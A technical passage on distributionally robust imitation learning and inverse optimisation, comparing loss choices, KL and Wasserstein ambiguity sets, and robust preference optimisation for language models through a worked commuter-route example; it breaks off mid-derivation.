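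Under log loss, the entropy is largest when $q=1/3$, so the worst demonstrator is uniform and the learner gives each position a probability of one third. Under 0-1 loss, the worst demonstrator is also uniform, because any other $q$ gives some position a probability above one third. The learner should guess position 1 a third of the time and may divide its other guesses between 0 and 2 in any way. It is then wrong two thirds of the time against every demonstrator in the set.

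Under squared distance, the variance is $2q$, which is largest when $q=1/2$, so the worst demonstrator spends half the time at 0 and half at 2. The learner always plays 1, and its worst-case loss is 1.

Log loss and 0-1 loss agree here only because the uniform distribution happens to have the right mean. Grünwald and Dawid work through the same example for other means, and at a mean of 1.5 every loss in the table has its own worst demonstrator. (The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the position that occurred counts as 1 and the others as 0.)

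| Loss | Generalised entropy | Worst demonstrator at mean 1 (positions 0, 1, 2) | Worst demonstrator at mean 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $-\sum p\log p$ | 33%, 33%, 33% | 12%, 27%, 62% |
| Brier score | $1-\sum p^2$ | 33%, 33%, 33% | 8%, 33%, 58% |
| 0-1 loss | $1-\max p$ | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
| Squared distance | variance | 50%, 0%, 50% | 25%, 0%, 75% |

A policy that is safe under one loss can be a poor choice under another. When the demonstrator's mean position is 1, a learner that picks each position a third of the time has a worst-case squared loss of 5/3. Always playing 1 reduces this to 1, but under 0-1 loss that policy is wrong every time if the demonstrator alternates between 0 and 2.

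The loss should therefore reflect how bad each mistake is in the task. If the three positions are points on a number line, position 1 is a sensible compromise. But if there is a tree at position 1, and positions 0 and 2 are the ways around it, a learner that uses squared distance will steer into the tree.

The choice of loss can also make the worst demonstrator identical to the recorded one, so that planning for the worst case adds no protection beyond planning for the record. Under 0-1 loss, the worst commuter takes C on 20% of mornings. Under the squared difference in minutes, the worst commuter in the same set is the recorded one, who takes A on 90% of mornings and B on 10%, because B is the slowest road and its travel time is furthest from the average.

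Log loss has the opposite tendency, because the learner has to give every action some probability or risk an infinite loss. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, object that the resulting policies put noticeable probability on actions no expert would take, especially when there are many actions. They use the Brier score, which allows probabilities of exactly zero, but this isn't always an improvement. With travel time as the only feature, the Brier learner predicts A on 80% of mornings and C on 20%, and gives no probability to B, which the commuter did take.

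### From whole policies to state-action marginals

Chen and colleagues' learner mixes complete deterministic policies, of which there are up to $|A|^{|S|T}$. Bashiri and colleagues' method works for losses that add up over states and actions. With these losses, the game depends on each player only through the marginals $p_t(s,a)$, the probability that the player is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. Two mixtures with the same marginals have the same expected loss and the same average features.

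A list of marginals is valid if it starts from the right distribution over states and, for every state $s'$ and step $t$, satisfies

$$\sum_{s,a}p_t(s,a)\,\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_a p_{t+1}(s',a).$$

The left side is the probability of arriving in $s'$, and the right side is the total probability of the actions taken there at the next step. Let $\Omega$ be the set of valid lists, $P$ the learner's marginals and $Q$ the imagined demonstrator's. The game becomes

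$$\min_w\ \max_{Q\in\Omega}\ \min_{P\in\Omega}\ \Big[\sum_t p_t^{\top}L\,q_t+w\cdot\Phi q_t\Big]-w\cdot\tilde\mu,$$

where $L$ is a matrix of losses for every combination of state-action pairs, $\Phi q_t$ gives the demonstrator's average features at step $t$, and $\tilde\mu$ is the recorded average of the feature totals.

Each player now has $|A||S|T$ variables. For a 9 by 9 grid with four actions and sixteen steps, that is 5,184 variables, compared with about $10^{780}$ deterministic policies. If the policy must be the same at every step, occupancy measures replace the marginals and the count falls to $|A||S|$, or 324.

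The faster algorithm requires a loss that is linear in the learner's probabilities, so it does not apply to log loss, which the theorem about maximum-entropy IRL uses. The choice of loss also affects computation in the work of Doko and colleagues, whose linear program depends on a limit on the sum of the absolute reward weights. Other common ways of limiting the weights make the problem NP-hard.

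### Solving the game and reading off an answer

Bashiri and colleagues simplify the game further by adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the reward weights. The best weights then have a formula,

$$w=\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\tilde\mu-\Phi\sum_t q_t\Big),$$

and substituting it removes $w$ from the problem:

$$\max_{Q\in\Omega}\ -\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big\lVert\tilde\mu-\Phi\sum_t q_t\Big\rVert^2+\min_{P\in\Omega}\sum_t p_t^{\top}L\,q_t.$$

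The worst-case demonstrator may now deviate from the recorded averages, with a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation. For the commuter under 0-1 loss, setting $\lambda=1$ lets this demonstrator take C on 24% of mornings instead of 20%. Their average drive is 31.2 minutes, 0.2 above the recorded average, so the weight on travel time is −0.2 per minute, the same as in the original game. A larger $\lambda$ allows a larger deviation.

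The algorithm then improves $Q$ step by step:

1. Hold $Q$ fixed and use a linear program to find the learner's best reply $P$.
2. Move $Q$ in the direction that raises the learner's loss and brings the averages closer to the record.
3. If the new $Q$ is not valid, replace it with the nearest valid one, measured by squared distance.
4. Repeat until $Q$ settles.

The third step is called projection. Without it, an update can produce negative probabilities, or a demonstrator who leaves a junction more often than they arrive at it. Bashiri and colleagues attach a multiplier to each flow condition, which leaves the simpler task of finding the nearest ordinary probability distribution at each time step. This takes little more than sorting a list of $|S||A|$ numbers.

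Marginals convert to a policy by the same division as occupancy measures, done separately for each step. Bashiri and colleagues say that either player's marginals can be used. $P$ gives the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, and $Q$ gives the worst-case demonstrator's policy. The two policies are the same under log loss but can be very different under other losses. In the three-position example with squared distance, a learner that copies the worst demonstrator has a worst-case loss of 2, twice that of a learner that stays at position 1.

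Grünwald and Dawid warn that under 0-1 loss, a best reply to the worst demonstrator need not be robust. If the demonstrator is uniform over three positions, every guess is right a third of the time, so always guessing position 0 is a best reply. But that guess is always wrong against a demonstrator who always stands at 1. An implementation therefore has to find the learner's equilibrium strategy, which may differ from the reply given by the last linear program.

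If a user instead gives the learned reward to a standard planner, the planner returns a deterministic policy. That policy is not optimized against the worst-case demonstrator, so the game's guarantee does not apply to it.

### Running times

Bashiri and colleagues compared the new algorithm with the double oracle method on Chen and colleagues' grid task. They ran both methods to the same tolerance and averaged the times over eight repetitions.

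| Problem size | New algorithm (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.6 | 30.1 | 19 times |
| 432 | 1.8 | 42.1 | 23 times |
| 1,024 | 6.0 | 141.1 | 24 times |
| 2,000 | 98.6 | 608.1 | 6 times |
| 3,500 | 496 | 2,020 | 4 times |
| 5,500 | 881 | 4,970 | 6 times |

The two methods reached almost the same cost at every size (−58.7 and −58.9 at the largest), so the new algorithm was faster without producing a worse answer.

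Between the smallest and largest problems, the running time of Bashiri and colleagues' algorithm rose about 550-fold and the double oracle method's about 165-fold, although they write that their method "scales very well". These tests did not show the exponential growth that the double oracle method can suffer in theory. The new algorithm is still the better choice at every size in the table. It is several times faster on the larger problems, but the timings don't show this advantage widening.

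### Four losses on a grid

A second experiment compared four losses by training stationary policies on 2 to 64 examples and counting how often each policy mispredicted actions. One loss penalised any mismatch between state-action pairs, one penalised a different action only when both players were in the same state, one was random, and one was the distance between the players' positions. Policies trained with the distance loss made the fewest wrong predictions.

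That result goes against the simple rule of training on whatever the final score measures. The loss that counts different actions in the same state seems closest to the misprediction rate, but a learner can also reduce it by avoiding the states the demonstrator visits. Avoiding those states doesn't reduce the distance loss, which also penalizes a near miss less than a wide one. Bashiri and colleagues conclude that the loss is a way to build in knowledge of the task. The experiment supports that for grids, where distance is an obvious measure, but it is less useful for choosing a loss when a task has no natural distance.

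### The highway study

The main test was a simulated three-lane highway. The learner's car could change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of the traffic. The features were the car's speed, its lane, and the distances to the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each lane, and the true reward was not linear in them. Bashiri and colleagues compared DROIL with maximum margin planning, Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and LEARCH, an imitation method related to maximum margin planning. They tested each on the original highway and on four new ones.

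DROIL did very well on both prediction accuracy and true reward. Both maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's method got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. Bashiri and colleagues explain that the demonstrator's departures from the optimum become more apparent with more examples. Sampling error cannot explain the decline, because more data would have reduced it.

The demonstrations were random samples from a maximum-entropy policy, so the simulated drivers made mistakes at random, and mistakes that lost more reward were less likely. No driver misjudged the speed of the traffic, as the commuter misjudged the bypass, or had a habit that worked against their own aims. The study tests resistance to noise but not to systematic biases like these.

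The study is also a limited test of the worst-case approach. It did not compare DROIL with maximum-entropy IRL, whose assumptions exactly match how the demonstrations were generated. DROIL used a uniformly random loss, so the study doesn't show the benefit of choosing a loss to suit the task. To be fair to methods without random policies, Bashiri and colleagues scored the deterministic policy that a planner produced from DROIL's learned reward, not the robust policy itself.

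### Beyond small problems

Bashiri and colleagues restricted their experiments to discrete or low-dimensional problems and left neural networks and very large state and action spaces to future work. Their algorithm requires a list of all states and actions and known transition probabilities. The loss matrix has one row and one column for every state-action pair, which makes about 105,000 entries even for the 9 by 9 grid.

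Lee and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that the corresponding game for the Brier score maximises causal Tsallis entropy. Instead of matching averages exactly, they trained a neural network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The learner is a second network, trained to make the two indistinguishable. It doesn't need a transition law, but it must be able to practise in the environment.

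As the number of demonstrations rose from 4 to 25, the method earned higher returns than its rivals on three of four simulated robot tasks and about the same as the best rival on the fourth. In a simpler test with four equally good goals, it learned to reach all four, while a similar method based on ordinary entropy tended to lose some of them. The experts in these tests had trained on the true reward, so the results show that the game can scale, but not that it protects against poor demonstrators.

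Most later methods with similar names scale up a different game between learner and adversary. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, Seo, Lee and colleagues use neural networks and an adversary that must obey the flow conditions, but the adversary chooses which states the learner will face. They say they are not addressing noisy demonstrations. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* reuses the name DROIL for a method applied to simulated walking robots, in which the adversary picks the dynamics. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) protects a drone against shifts caused by its own learned policy and by an uncertain environment. All three treat the expert's choices as the standard to imitate, so a worst case over states or dynamics would not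 address a commuter's mistaken belief about the bypass.

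## KL balls and Wasserstein balls: which other demonstrators each admits

A moment set fixes a few averages of the recorded behaviour and lets everything else vary. KL balls and Wasserstein balls instead admit any demonstrator whose behaviour differs from the full record by a limited amount. They measure that amount differently, which matters most for actions the demonstrator never took.

### The KL ball reweights the record

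A KL ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution $Q$ whose divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)$ from the recorded distribution $\hat P$ is at most $\rho$. Searching the whole ball for the largest expected loss $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]$ would be slow, but a price can replace the limit. Suppose the adversary may choose any $Q$, but pays $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence above $\rho$ and receives $\lambda$ for each unit below it. Its payoff is

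$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]-\lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)-\rho\big).$$

Distributions inside the ball never lose from this arrangement, so the best payoff is at least as large as the true worst case, whatever the price. The adversary's best choice is

$$Q_\lambda(z)=\frac{\hat P(z)\,e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell(Z)/\lambda}\big]},$$

because any other $Q$ earns less by exactly $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\lambda)$. Substituting $Q_\lambda$ and choosing the price that gives the lowest bound leads to

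$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell(Z)/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal whenever the radius is positive. The right side, called the dual, has one unknown number and needs only the recorded data.

The minimizing value of $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the radius. The adversary's distribution $Q_\lambda$ stays close to the recorded data when $\lambda$ is large, and puts almost all its probability on the recorded outcome with the highest loss when $\lambda$ is near zero.

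For the learner that always predicts road A and loses a point for each mistake, the minimum at $\rho=0.05$ is at $\lambda\approx1.17$. Each B morning then counts $e^{1/1.17}\approx2.35$ times as much as an A morning, which raises road B's probability from 10% to about 21%. Increasing the radius to 0.06 would add roughly one more percentage point.

Road C's probability stays at zero because $Q_\lambda$ only multiplies the recorded frequencies. Once $\rho$ reaches $\log 10\approx2.3$, the ball contains a commuter who takes B every day, and increasing $\rho$ further makes no difference to this learner.

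This restriction affects only one of the three roads, but it would affect nearly every possible value if the learner recorded something continuous, such as steering angles. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) points out that a KL ball around a finite sample excludes every continuous distribution, so it would always exclude the true one.

One way to admit C is to centre the KL ball on the maximum-entropy prediction, which already gives C some probability. The adversary can then raise that probability further. But the learner loses one point under either B or C, so the adversary multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and C remains more than five times as likely as B.

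Another way is to swap the two distributions in the divergence. Kuhn and colleagues call the result a likelihood ambiguity set because, for discrete data, it contains the distributions that make the record sufficiently probable. With a radius of 0.05, it allows C on up to 4.9% of mornings. But every distribution in it must give positive probability to everything in the record, so if the B mornings are missed turns, the set excludes a commuter who never misses a turn.

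### The Wasserstein ball moves the record

The Wasserstein distance depends on the transport cost $d$ between outcomes, which is also called the ground distance. For a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the same pricing argument applies. The adversary pays $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and can then treat each of the $N$ recorded outcomes $\hat z_i$ separately, moving it wherever the loss minus the transport charge is highest. The dual is

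$$\sup_{W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,\hat z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

The inner search covers every possible $z$, including those not in the record. This can make the Wasserstein dual harder to compute than the KL dual, although in inverse optimisation the Wasserstein dual can reduce to a conic program.

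Suppose any two different roads are one unit apart, and let $\varepsilon=0.05$. Moving an A morning to B or C gains the adversary one point and costs $\lambda$. A B morning already costs the learner a point, so the adversary leaves it alone. The expression to minimise is

$$0.05\lambda+0.9\max(0,\,1-\lambda)+0.1,$$

which is lowest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 0.15. The adversary has moved 5% of mornings away from A, and all of them can go to C. They could equally go to B, since the two roads are the same distance away and cost the learner the same.

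As in the KL case, $\lambda$ is the extra loss per unit of radius. Here it is also the threshold for moving a morning, since the adversary does so only if the move adds at least $\lambda$ points of loss per unit of distance. Kuhn and colleagues describe a related shortcut, an upper bound on the worst-case loss equal to the recorded loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the steepest rate at which the loss changes with distance. For this learner the bound is $0.1+0.05\times1$, which equals the worst-case loss.

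The two radii of 0.05 are in different units, so the KL ball's larger worst-case loss does not make it the more cautious choice in general. The Wasserstein radius is simpler to interpret here: with unit distances, it is the largest share of mornings that the adversary may change. Kuhn and colleagues connect such a ball to the classic contamination model in robust statistics, in which a fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source. If an unrelated cause determined 5% of the commuter's mornings, a ball of radius 0.05 around the resulting long-run frequencies would contain the uncontaminated behaviour.

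*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes that if all distances are finite, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains distributions that give C some probability.

### The ground distance says which behaviours are alike

A KL ball does not depend on what the actions are. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that worst cases over KL balls are law invariant, meaning they depend only on how often each size of loss occurs. If road B led to the wrong town, the KL calculation would not change as long as the loss for a wrong prediction was still one point.

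*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* shows why this can be a problem by comparing the brightness histogram of an observed image with those of the true image and of one too dark to make out. The KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and only 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance is 30.70 for the true image and 84.03 for the dark one. It reverses the order because a small change in brightness adds little to it.

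For behaviour, the user has to decide what counts as a small change. Measuring distance by travel time, as in the first Wasserstein example, favours moves to C. A user who thinks missed turns are the most likely error might choose differently. If roads A and B share every junction except the one where the commuter sometimes misses the turn, the user could set the distance between them to 0.2 and leave C one unit from both. With the same record and the same radius of 0.05, the adversary can now move 25% of mornings from A to B, but still only 5% to C. The learner's worst-case loss rises from 0.15 to 0.35.

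The ground distance is therefore an assumption about the demonstrator, and the recorded choices alone do not determine it. A user who measures the distance between roads by travel time assumes that the commuter confuses roads with similar travel times. The user might have evidence, such as a map of the junctions or a study of driving errors, that better supports a different distance.

Users can also combine the sets. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) does this for uncertain rewards and transitions, so that a set built from data can also use what the user knows about its structure. Suppose the user trusts the commuter's average drive of 31 minutes and also lets the road change on at most 5% of mornings, with all roads one unit apart. The worst-case demonstrator then takes A on 87.5% of mornings, B on 7.5% and C on 5%. The learner's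 worst-case loss is 0.125, compared with 0.2 for the moment set alone and 0.15 for the Wasserstein ball alone.

### Slips, omissions and habits

The table gives the radius each set would need to include four other commuters. The Wasserstein column uses unit distances.

| Commuter the learner would like to include | KL ball | Likelihood set | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A: the B mornings were slips | 0.105 | never | 0.10 |
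| A 85.5%, B 9.5%, C 5%: the record missed C by chance | never | 0.051 | 0.05 |
| Always B: A was a habit, because of the bakery | 2.30 | never | 0.90 |
| Always C: the commuter did not know about the bypass | never | never | 1.00 |

A KL ball can represent slips and habits only as wrong proportions among roads the commuter has taken. It includes the commuter who should have avoided the bakery by taking B, because B appears in the record. If C were the road that avoids the bakery, no KL ball would include that commuter. The Wasserstein ball can represent all four cases, but the bypass requires a radius of 1. With unit distances between roads, a ball of that size contains every distribution over the three roads, so the record no longer limits the adversary.

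The learner plans for the demonstrator in the set that is worst for it, even when the set also contains the intended behaviour. The KL ball of radius 0.105 contains the commuter who never misses the turn, but the adversary picks one who misses it more often than in the data, taking B on about 26% of mornings.

### Methods with similar names

Several methods use the Wasserstein distance, or the word "distributional", without an ambiguity set. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) trains a learner to reduce the distance between its own occupancy measure and the expert's, with a bonus for randomness. Its adversary chooses a reward function that separates the two behaviours as much as possible while changing by at most one unit per unit of ground distance, but the expert's behaviour stays fixed. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot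 and colleagues, 2020) has no adversary. It matches each of the learner's steps to the nearest expert steps still available, which gives an upper bound on the distance, and rewards the learner for keeping that bound small.

Their method taught a simulated humanoid to run from a single demonstration, with an average score above 7,000, when other work had treated 5,000, the score for standing, as success. But both methods use the distance as a training loss and the record as the target, whereas a Wasserstein ball uses the record only as its centre. Without the bonus for randomness, a learner that minimised its distance to the commuter's record would take B on 10% of mornings, reproducing the missed turns as well.

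Distributional IRL concerns uncertainty in the rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a probability distribution over rewards for each state and action instead of a single value. It looks for rewards under which, for every threshold, the expert's return is no more likely than the learner's to fall below it. The method can explain why a commuter prefers a reliable 30-minute road to one that takes either 20 or 40 minutes. One of the paper's tests used mouse behaviour with dopamine recordings, where the reward signal varies from trial to trial. The method does not plan against a set of possible demonstrators.

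### The same balls around human preferences

Since 2025, researchers have applied the ambiguity-set construction to another kind of human data. Developers of language models ask people to compare two responses to a prompt, then train the model on their choices. Like IRL, this usually assumes a hidden reward: the person is more likely to prefer the response with the higher reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model without estimating that reward separately. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to a prompt $x$, its loss is

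$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\beta$ is a scale and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The loss is low when training has made the preferred response relatively more likely.

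*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts a ball around the distribution of whole comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a choice. The KL version gives comparison $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, the same formula as the worst-case commuter's. The user fixes $\tau$, which plays the role of $\lambda$, rather than the radius, so the size of the corresponding ball changes as the losses change during training. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty for how steeply the loss changes around each comparison, which approximates the worst case for small balls.

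For a simple class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust solution shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons, while the corresponding rate for ordinary DPO is $n^{-1/2}$. Halving these bounds takes sixteen times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could show that the robust methods match DPO's rate.

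In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the test preferences towards anger. DPO got much worse as this shift grew, while both robust versions stayed stable. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, a model wrote ten responses, and an automated scorer called ArmoRM picked the best and worst to form a comparison. They then tested the models on six public benchmarks, three of which appear below.

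| Model and method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, Wasserstein version | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, KL version | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion, KL version ($\tau=0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

On the other three benchmarks, the robust versions of these two models scored 0.00 to 0.04 higher than DPO. The KL version made the largest gains, so being limited to recorded comparisons did not obviously hurt it here. But its multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36 on the largest model, and the gains for the 1-billion-parameter model were smaller. The benchmarks also test abilities such as mathematics and do not directly measure whether a model satisfies people with different preferences.

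Automated scorers supplied all the preferences in these experiments, so the tests show how the methods respond when the scoring standard changes but provide no direct evidence about human annotators who make mistakes. Reweighting could make such mistakes more harmful. With $\tau=0.01$, a comparison gets more than seven times the weight of one whose loss is 0.02 lower. A comparison can have a high loss because it represents a neglected group of users or because the annotator chose the wrong response, and the formula weights both cases the same way. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations of robust DPO. It adds that the transport cost in the Wasserstein version may not reflect what people consider similar.

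Other recent methods restrict which part of the data the adversary can change. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects against changes in the prompts, using a ball that limits how much probability can move but not how far. *TPO* (2026) lets the mix of user groups change, as well as the prompts and preferences within each group, but keeps how response pairs are generated fixed. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets only the preferences change. It argues that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses, but is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about what people prefer.

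## Learning an objective from observed decisions with a Wasserstein ball

So far the commuter has chosen between the same three roads under the same conditions every morning. Real choices usually respond to changing prices, weather or roadworks, and those responses help reveal what a person cares about. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) puts a Wasserstein ball around records of changing conditions and the choices made under them.

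The demonstrator sees a signal $s$ and picks a decision $x$ from the feasible set $\mathbb{X}(s)$, aiming to minimise a cost $F(s,x)$. The learner has $N$ recorded pairs $(\hat s_i,\hat x_i)$ and knows the feasible set for each signal, but not the cost. It searches a family of candidate costs $F_\theta$ for one that makes the recorded decisions optimal or nearly so, then uses that cost to predict responses to new signals.

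In IRL, the observed decision is a whole policy. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) describes IRL as an inverse optimisation problem because IRL searches for the cost function that an optimal agent is minimising. If policies are represented by their occupancy measures, planning becomes a single decision with a linear objective, where $\theta$ is the negative of the reward. The starting state can serve as the signal. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues' experiments all use one-step decisions, such as what to buy at today's prices.

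Suppose road A (30 minutes) has a toll of $4, road C (35 minutes) has a toll of $3, and road B (40 minutes) is free. The learner assumes that the commuter minimises the toll plus $v$ dollars per minute of driving, and has to infer $v$.

### Three ways to score a candidate objective

The predictability loss is the squared distance between the recorded decision and the nearest decision that is optimal under the candidate cost:

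$$\ell^{p}_\theta(s,x)=\min_{y\in\mathbb{X}^\star_\theta(s)}\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathbb{X}^\star_\theta(s)$ contains the optimal decisions. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) introduced this approach. It measures what the learner wants to know, which is how far its predictions are from the demonstrator's behaviour.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues propose the suboptimality loss, which is the extra cost of the recorded decision compared with the best one available:

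$$\ell^{s}_\theta(s,x)=\max_{y\in\mathbb{X}(s)}\big[F_\theta(s,x)-F_\theta(s,y)\big].$$

The first-order loss comes from earlier work. It replaces the cost with its tangent at the recorded decision, and asks how much the demonstrator could have saved if costs kept changing at that rate:

$$\ell^{f}_\theta(s,x)=\max_{y\in\mathbb{X}(s)}\ \nabla_xF_\theta(s,x)\cdot(x-y).$$

If the candidate cost is convex and differentiable in the decision, all three losses are zero exactly when the recorded decision is optimal, and

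$$\ell^{f}_\theta\ \ge\ \ell^{s}_\theta\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\ell^{p}_\theta.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures the curvature of the cost, which determines how quickly the cost rises away from the optimum. Suppose the commuter can leave at any time between 7:00 and 9:00, and the candidate cost is the squared number of minutes from 8:00. If the commuter leaves at 8:10, the predictability and suboptimality losses are both 100. The first-order loss is 1,400, because the tangent at 8:10 falls all the way back to 7:00. In this example $\kappa=2$, so the second inequality is an equality.

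Minimising the predictability loss is NP-hard even when the demonstrator's own problem is convex. Predicting the decision for each candidate $\theta$ requires solving that problem, and a tiny change in $\theta$ can switch the prediction from one road to another. The other two losses lead to convex problems when the demonstrator's objective is linear in $\theta$. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prefer the suboptimality loss because it gives the tighter bound on the predictability loss. If the average suboptimality loss is at most $J$, the average predictability loss is at most $2J/\kappa$.

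That bound doesn't hold for linear costs, whose curvature is zero, so the suboptimality loss can be almost zero even when the prediction is far from the observed decision. With $v=0.41$, road A costs $16.30 and road B costs $16.40, so a morning on road B has a suboptimality loss of only 10 cents. But the learner predicts A, which differs from B by ten minutes and $4.

The appropriate loss also depends on how the demonstrator errs. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) matches distance-based losses to errors in carrying out an optimal decision, such as a missed turn. It matches the suboptimality loss to changes in the objective before the decision, as when the commuter cares less about time on some mornings.

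The record of 90% A and 10% B has an average suboptimality loss of zero at $v=0.40$, because A and B then cost the same. If the commuter values time at a dollar a minute and took B only by missing a turn, these few mistakes have cut the estimate by more than half. In *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, Kitaoka (2026) observes that existing methods for mixed-integer linear programs learn such compromise weights from suboptimal decisions, and proposes looking instead for weights whose optimal decision beats the recorded one in every component. This method could not correct the missed turns here, because no road beats B on both time and toll.

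### What the ball adds

The robust learner chooses the $\theta$ with the lowest worst-case risk over a 1-Wasserstein ball around the recorded pairs:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{CVaR}^{Q}_\alpha(\ell_\theta),\qquad
\mathrm{CVaR}^{Q}_\alpha(\ell)=\inf_\tau\ \tau+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\max(\ell-\tau,0)\big].$$

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the largest possible loss. The Wasserstein distance covers both signals and decisions, so the adversary can change the conditions the demonstrator faced as well as the response. If the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case risk computed in training, called the certificate, is an upper bound on the risk on new decisions.

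For a commuter who has taken A every morning, the suboptimality loss is zero at every $v$ of at least 40 cents, because each of these values makes A optimal. More mornings like these would not narrow the range. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem: when a decision is at a corner of the feasible set, it is optimal for a cone of cost vectors, and repeated observations of the same decision cannot shrink that cone.

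The ball does pick a single value of $v$. Let the distance between roads be the difference in their travel times, and let the radius be half a minute. The adversary gains most by moving 10% of mornings from A to C, which costs the commuter $5v-1$ dollars more per morning than A. The worst-case average loss is therefore $0.5v-0.1$ dollars. It is smallest at the bottom of the range, $v=0.40$, where the certificate is 10 cents.

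Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues interpret the robust problem as regularisation, which adds a penalty to prevent overfitting. Here the penalty favours a low value of time because a low value makes departures from A less costly, but the record contains no evidence that the value is low. If A's toll rises to $5, the learner predicts a switch to B, whereas a commuter who values time at a dollar a minute would stay on A. The ball also does not undo the effect of missed turns. For the record in which the commuter takes B on 10% of mornings, a radius of half a minute leaves the estimate at 40 cents.

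*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (2024) criticizes the guarantee more broadly. The suboptimality loss compares decisions using the estimated objective, so a low loss does not ensure that the learner's suggestions are good under the true one. After the toll rise, the learner's estimate makes B a dollar cheaper than A, but taking B would leave the commuter who values time at a dollar a minute $5 worse off.

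### From the ball to a finite program

The worst-case problem involves a search over infinitely many distributions for every candidate $\theta$. For linear costs $F_\theta(s,x)=\theta\cdot x$, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.2 that the whole problem is equivalent to a finite conic program, a kind of convex problem that standard software can solve. The signals and decisions must satisfy conic constraints, of which ordinary linear inequalities are the simplest case:

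$$Cs\ge d,\qquad Wx\ge Hs+h.$$

The proof first uses a minimax theorem to swap the maximisation over $Q$ with the minimisation over $\tau$ in the definition of CVaR. For each $\tau$, the inner problem is then to maximise the expectation of $\max(\ell_\theta-\tau,0)$ over $Q$.

Next, as in the earlier Wasserstein dual, a price $\lambda$ per unit of distance replaces the limit on the radius, and the adversary treats each recorded pair separately. Let $r_i$ be an upper limit on the net gain from moving pair $i$. The worst-case expectation is the smallest value of

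$$\varepsilon\lambda+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_i$$

for which no possible move brings a net gain above $r_i$:

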